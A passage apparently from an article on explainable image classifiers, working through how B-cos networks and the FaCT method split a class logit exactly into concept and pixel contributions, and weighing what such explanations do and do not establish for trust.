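concept activation = contribution of pixel 1 + contribution of pixel 2 + …

Both sums are exact. In one photograph of a school bus, a "yellow" concept supplied 4.3 per cent of the "school bus" logit, and the pixel sum shows where in the picture the yellow came from. The network remains competitive on ImageNet.

An exact contribution still differs from the effect of removing a concept, because the effective weights change with the inputs. In the simplest version, a B-cos unit multiplies the weighted sum of its inputs by the cosine of the angle between inputs and weights. With weights (0.6, 0.8) and inputs (3, 4), the cosine is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the first input contributes 1.8. If we set that input to 0, the weighted sum is 3.2 and the cosine falls to 0.8, so the output drops by 2.44 to 2.56.

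In the argument from a passed check to trust, FaCT strongly supports Use, since the user can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a particular logit. It also helps with Exclusivity, because any shortcut must appear somewhere in the sum of concept contributions, though someone still has to recognise it there. FaCT doesn't establish Measurement, because the network learns its own concepts and people name them afterwards, so a name can be wrong, as with the channels in concept relevance propagation. It doesn't establish Relevance or Stability either, since the contributions would add up just as exactly for a wrong diagnosis.
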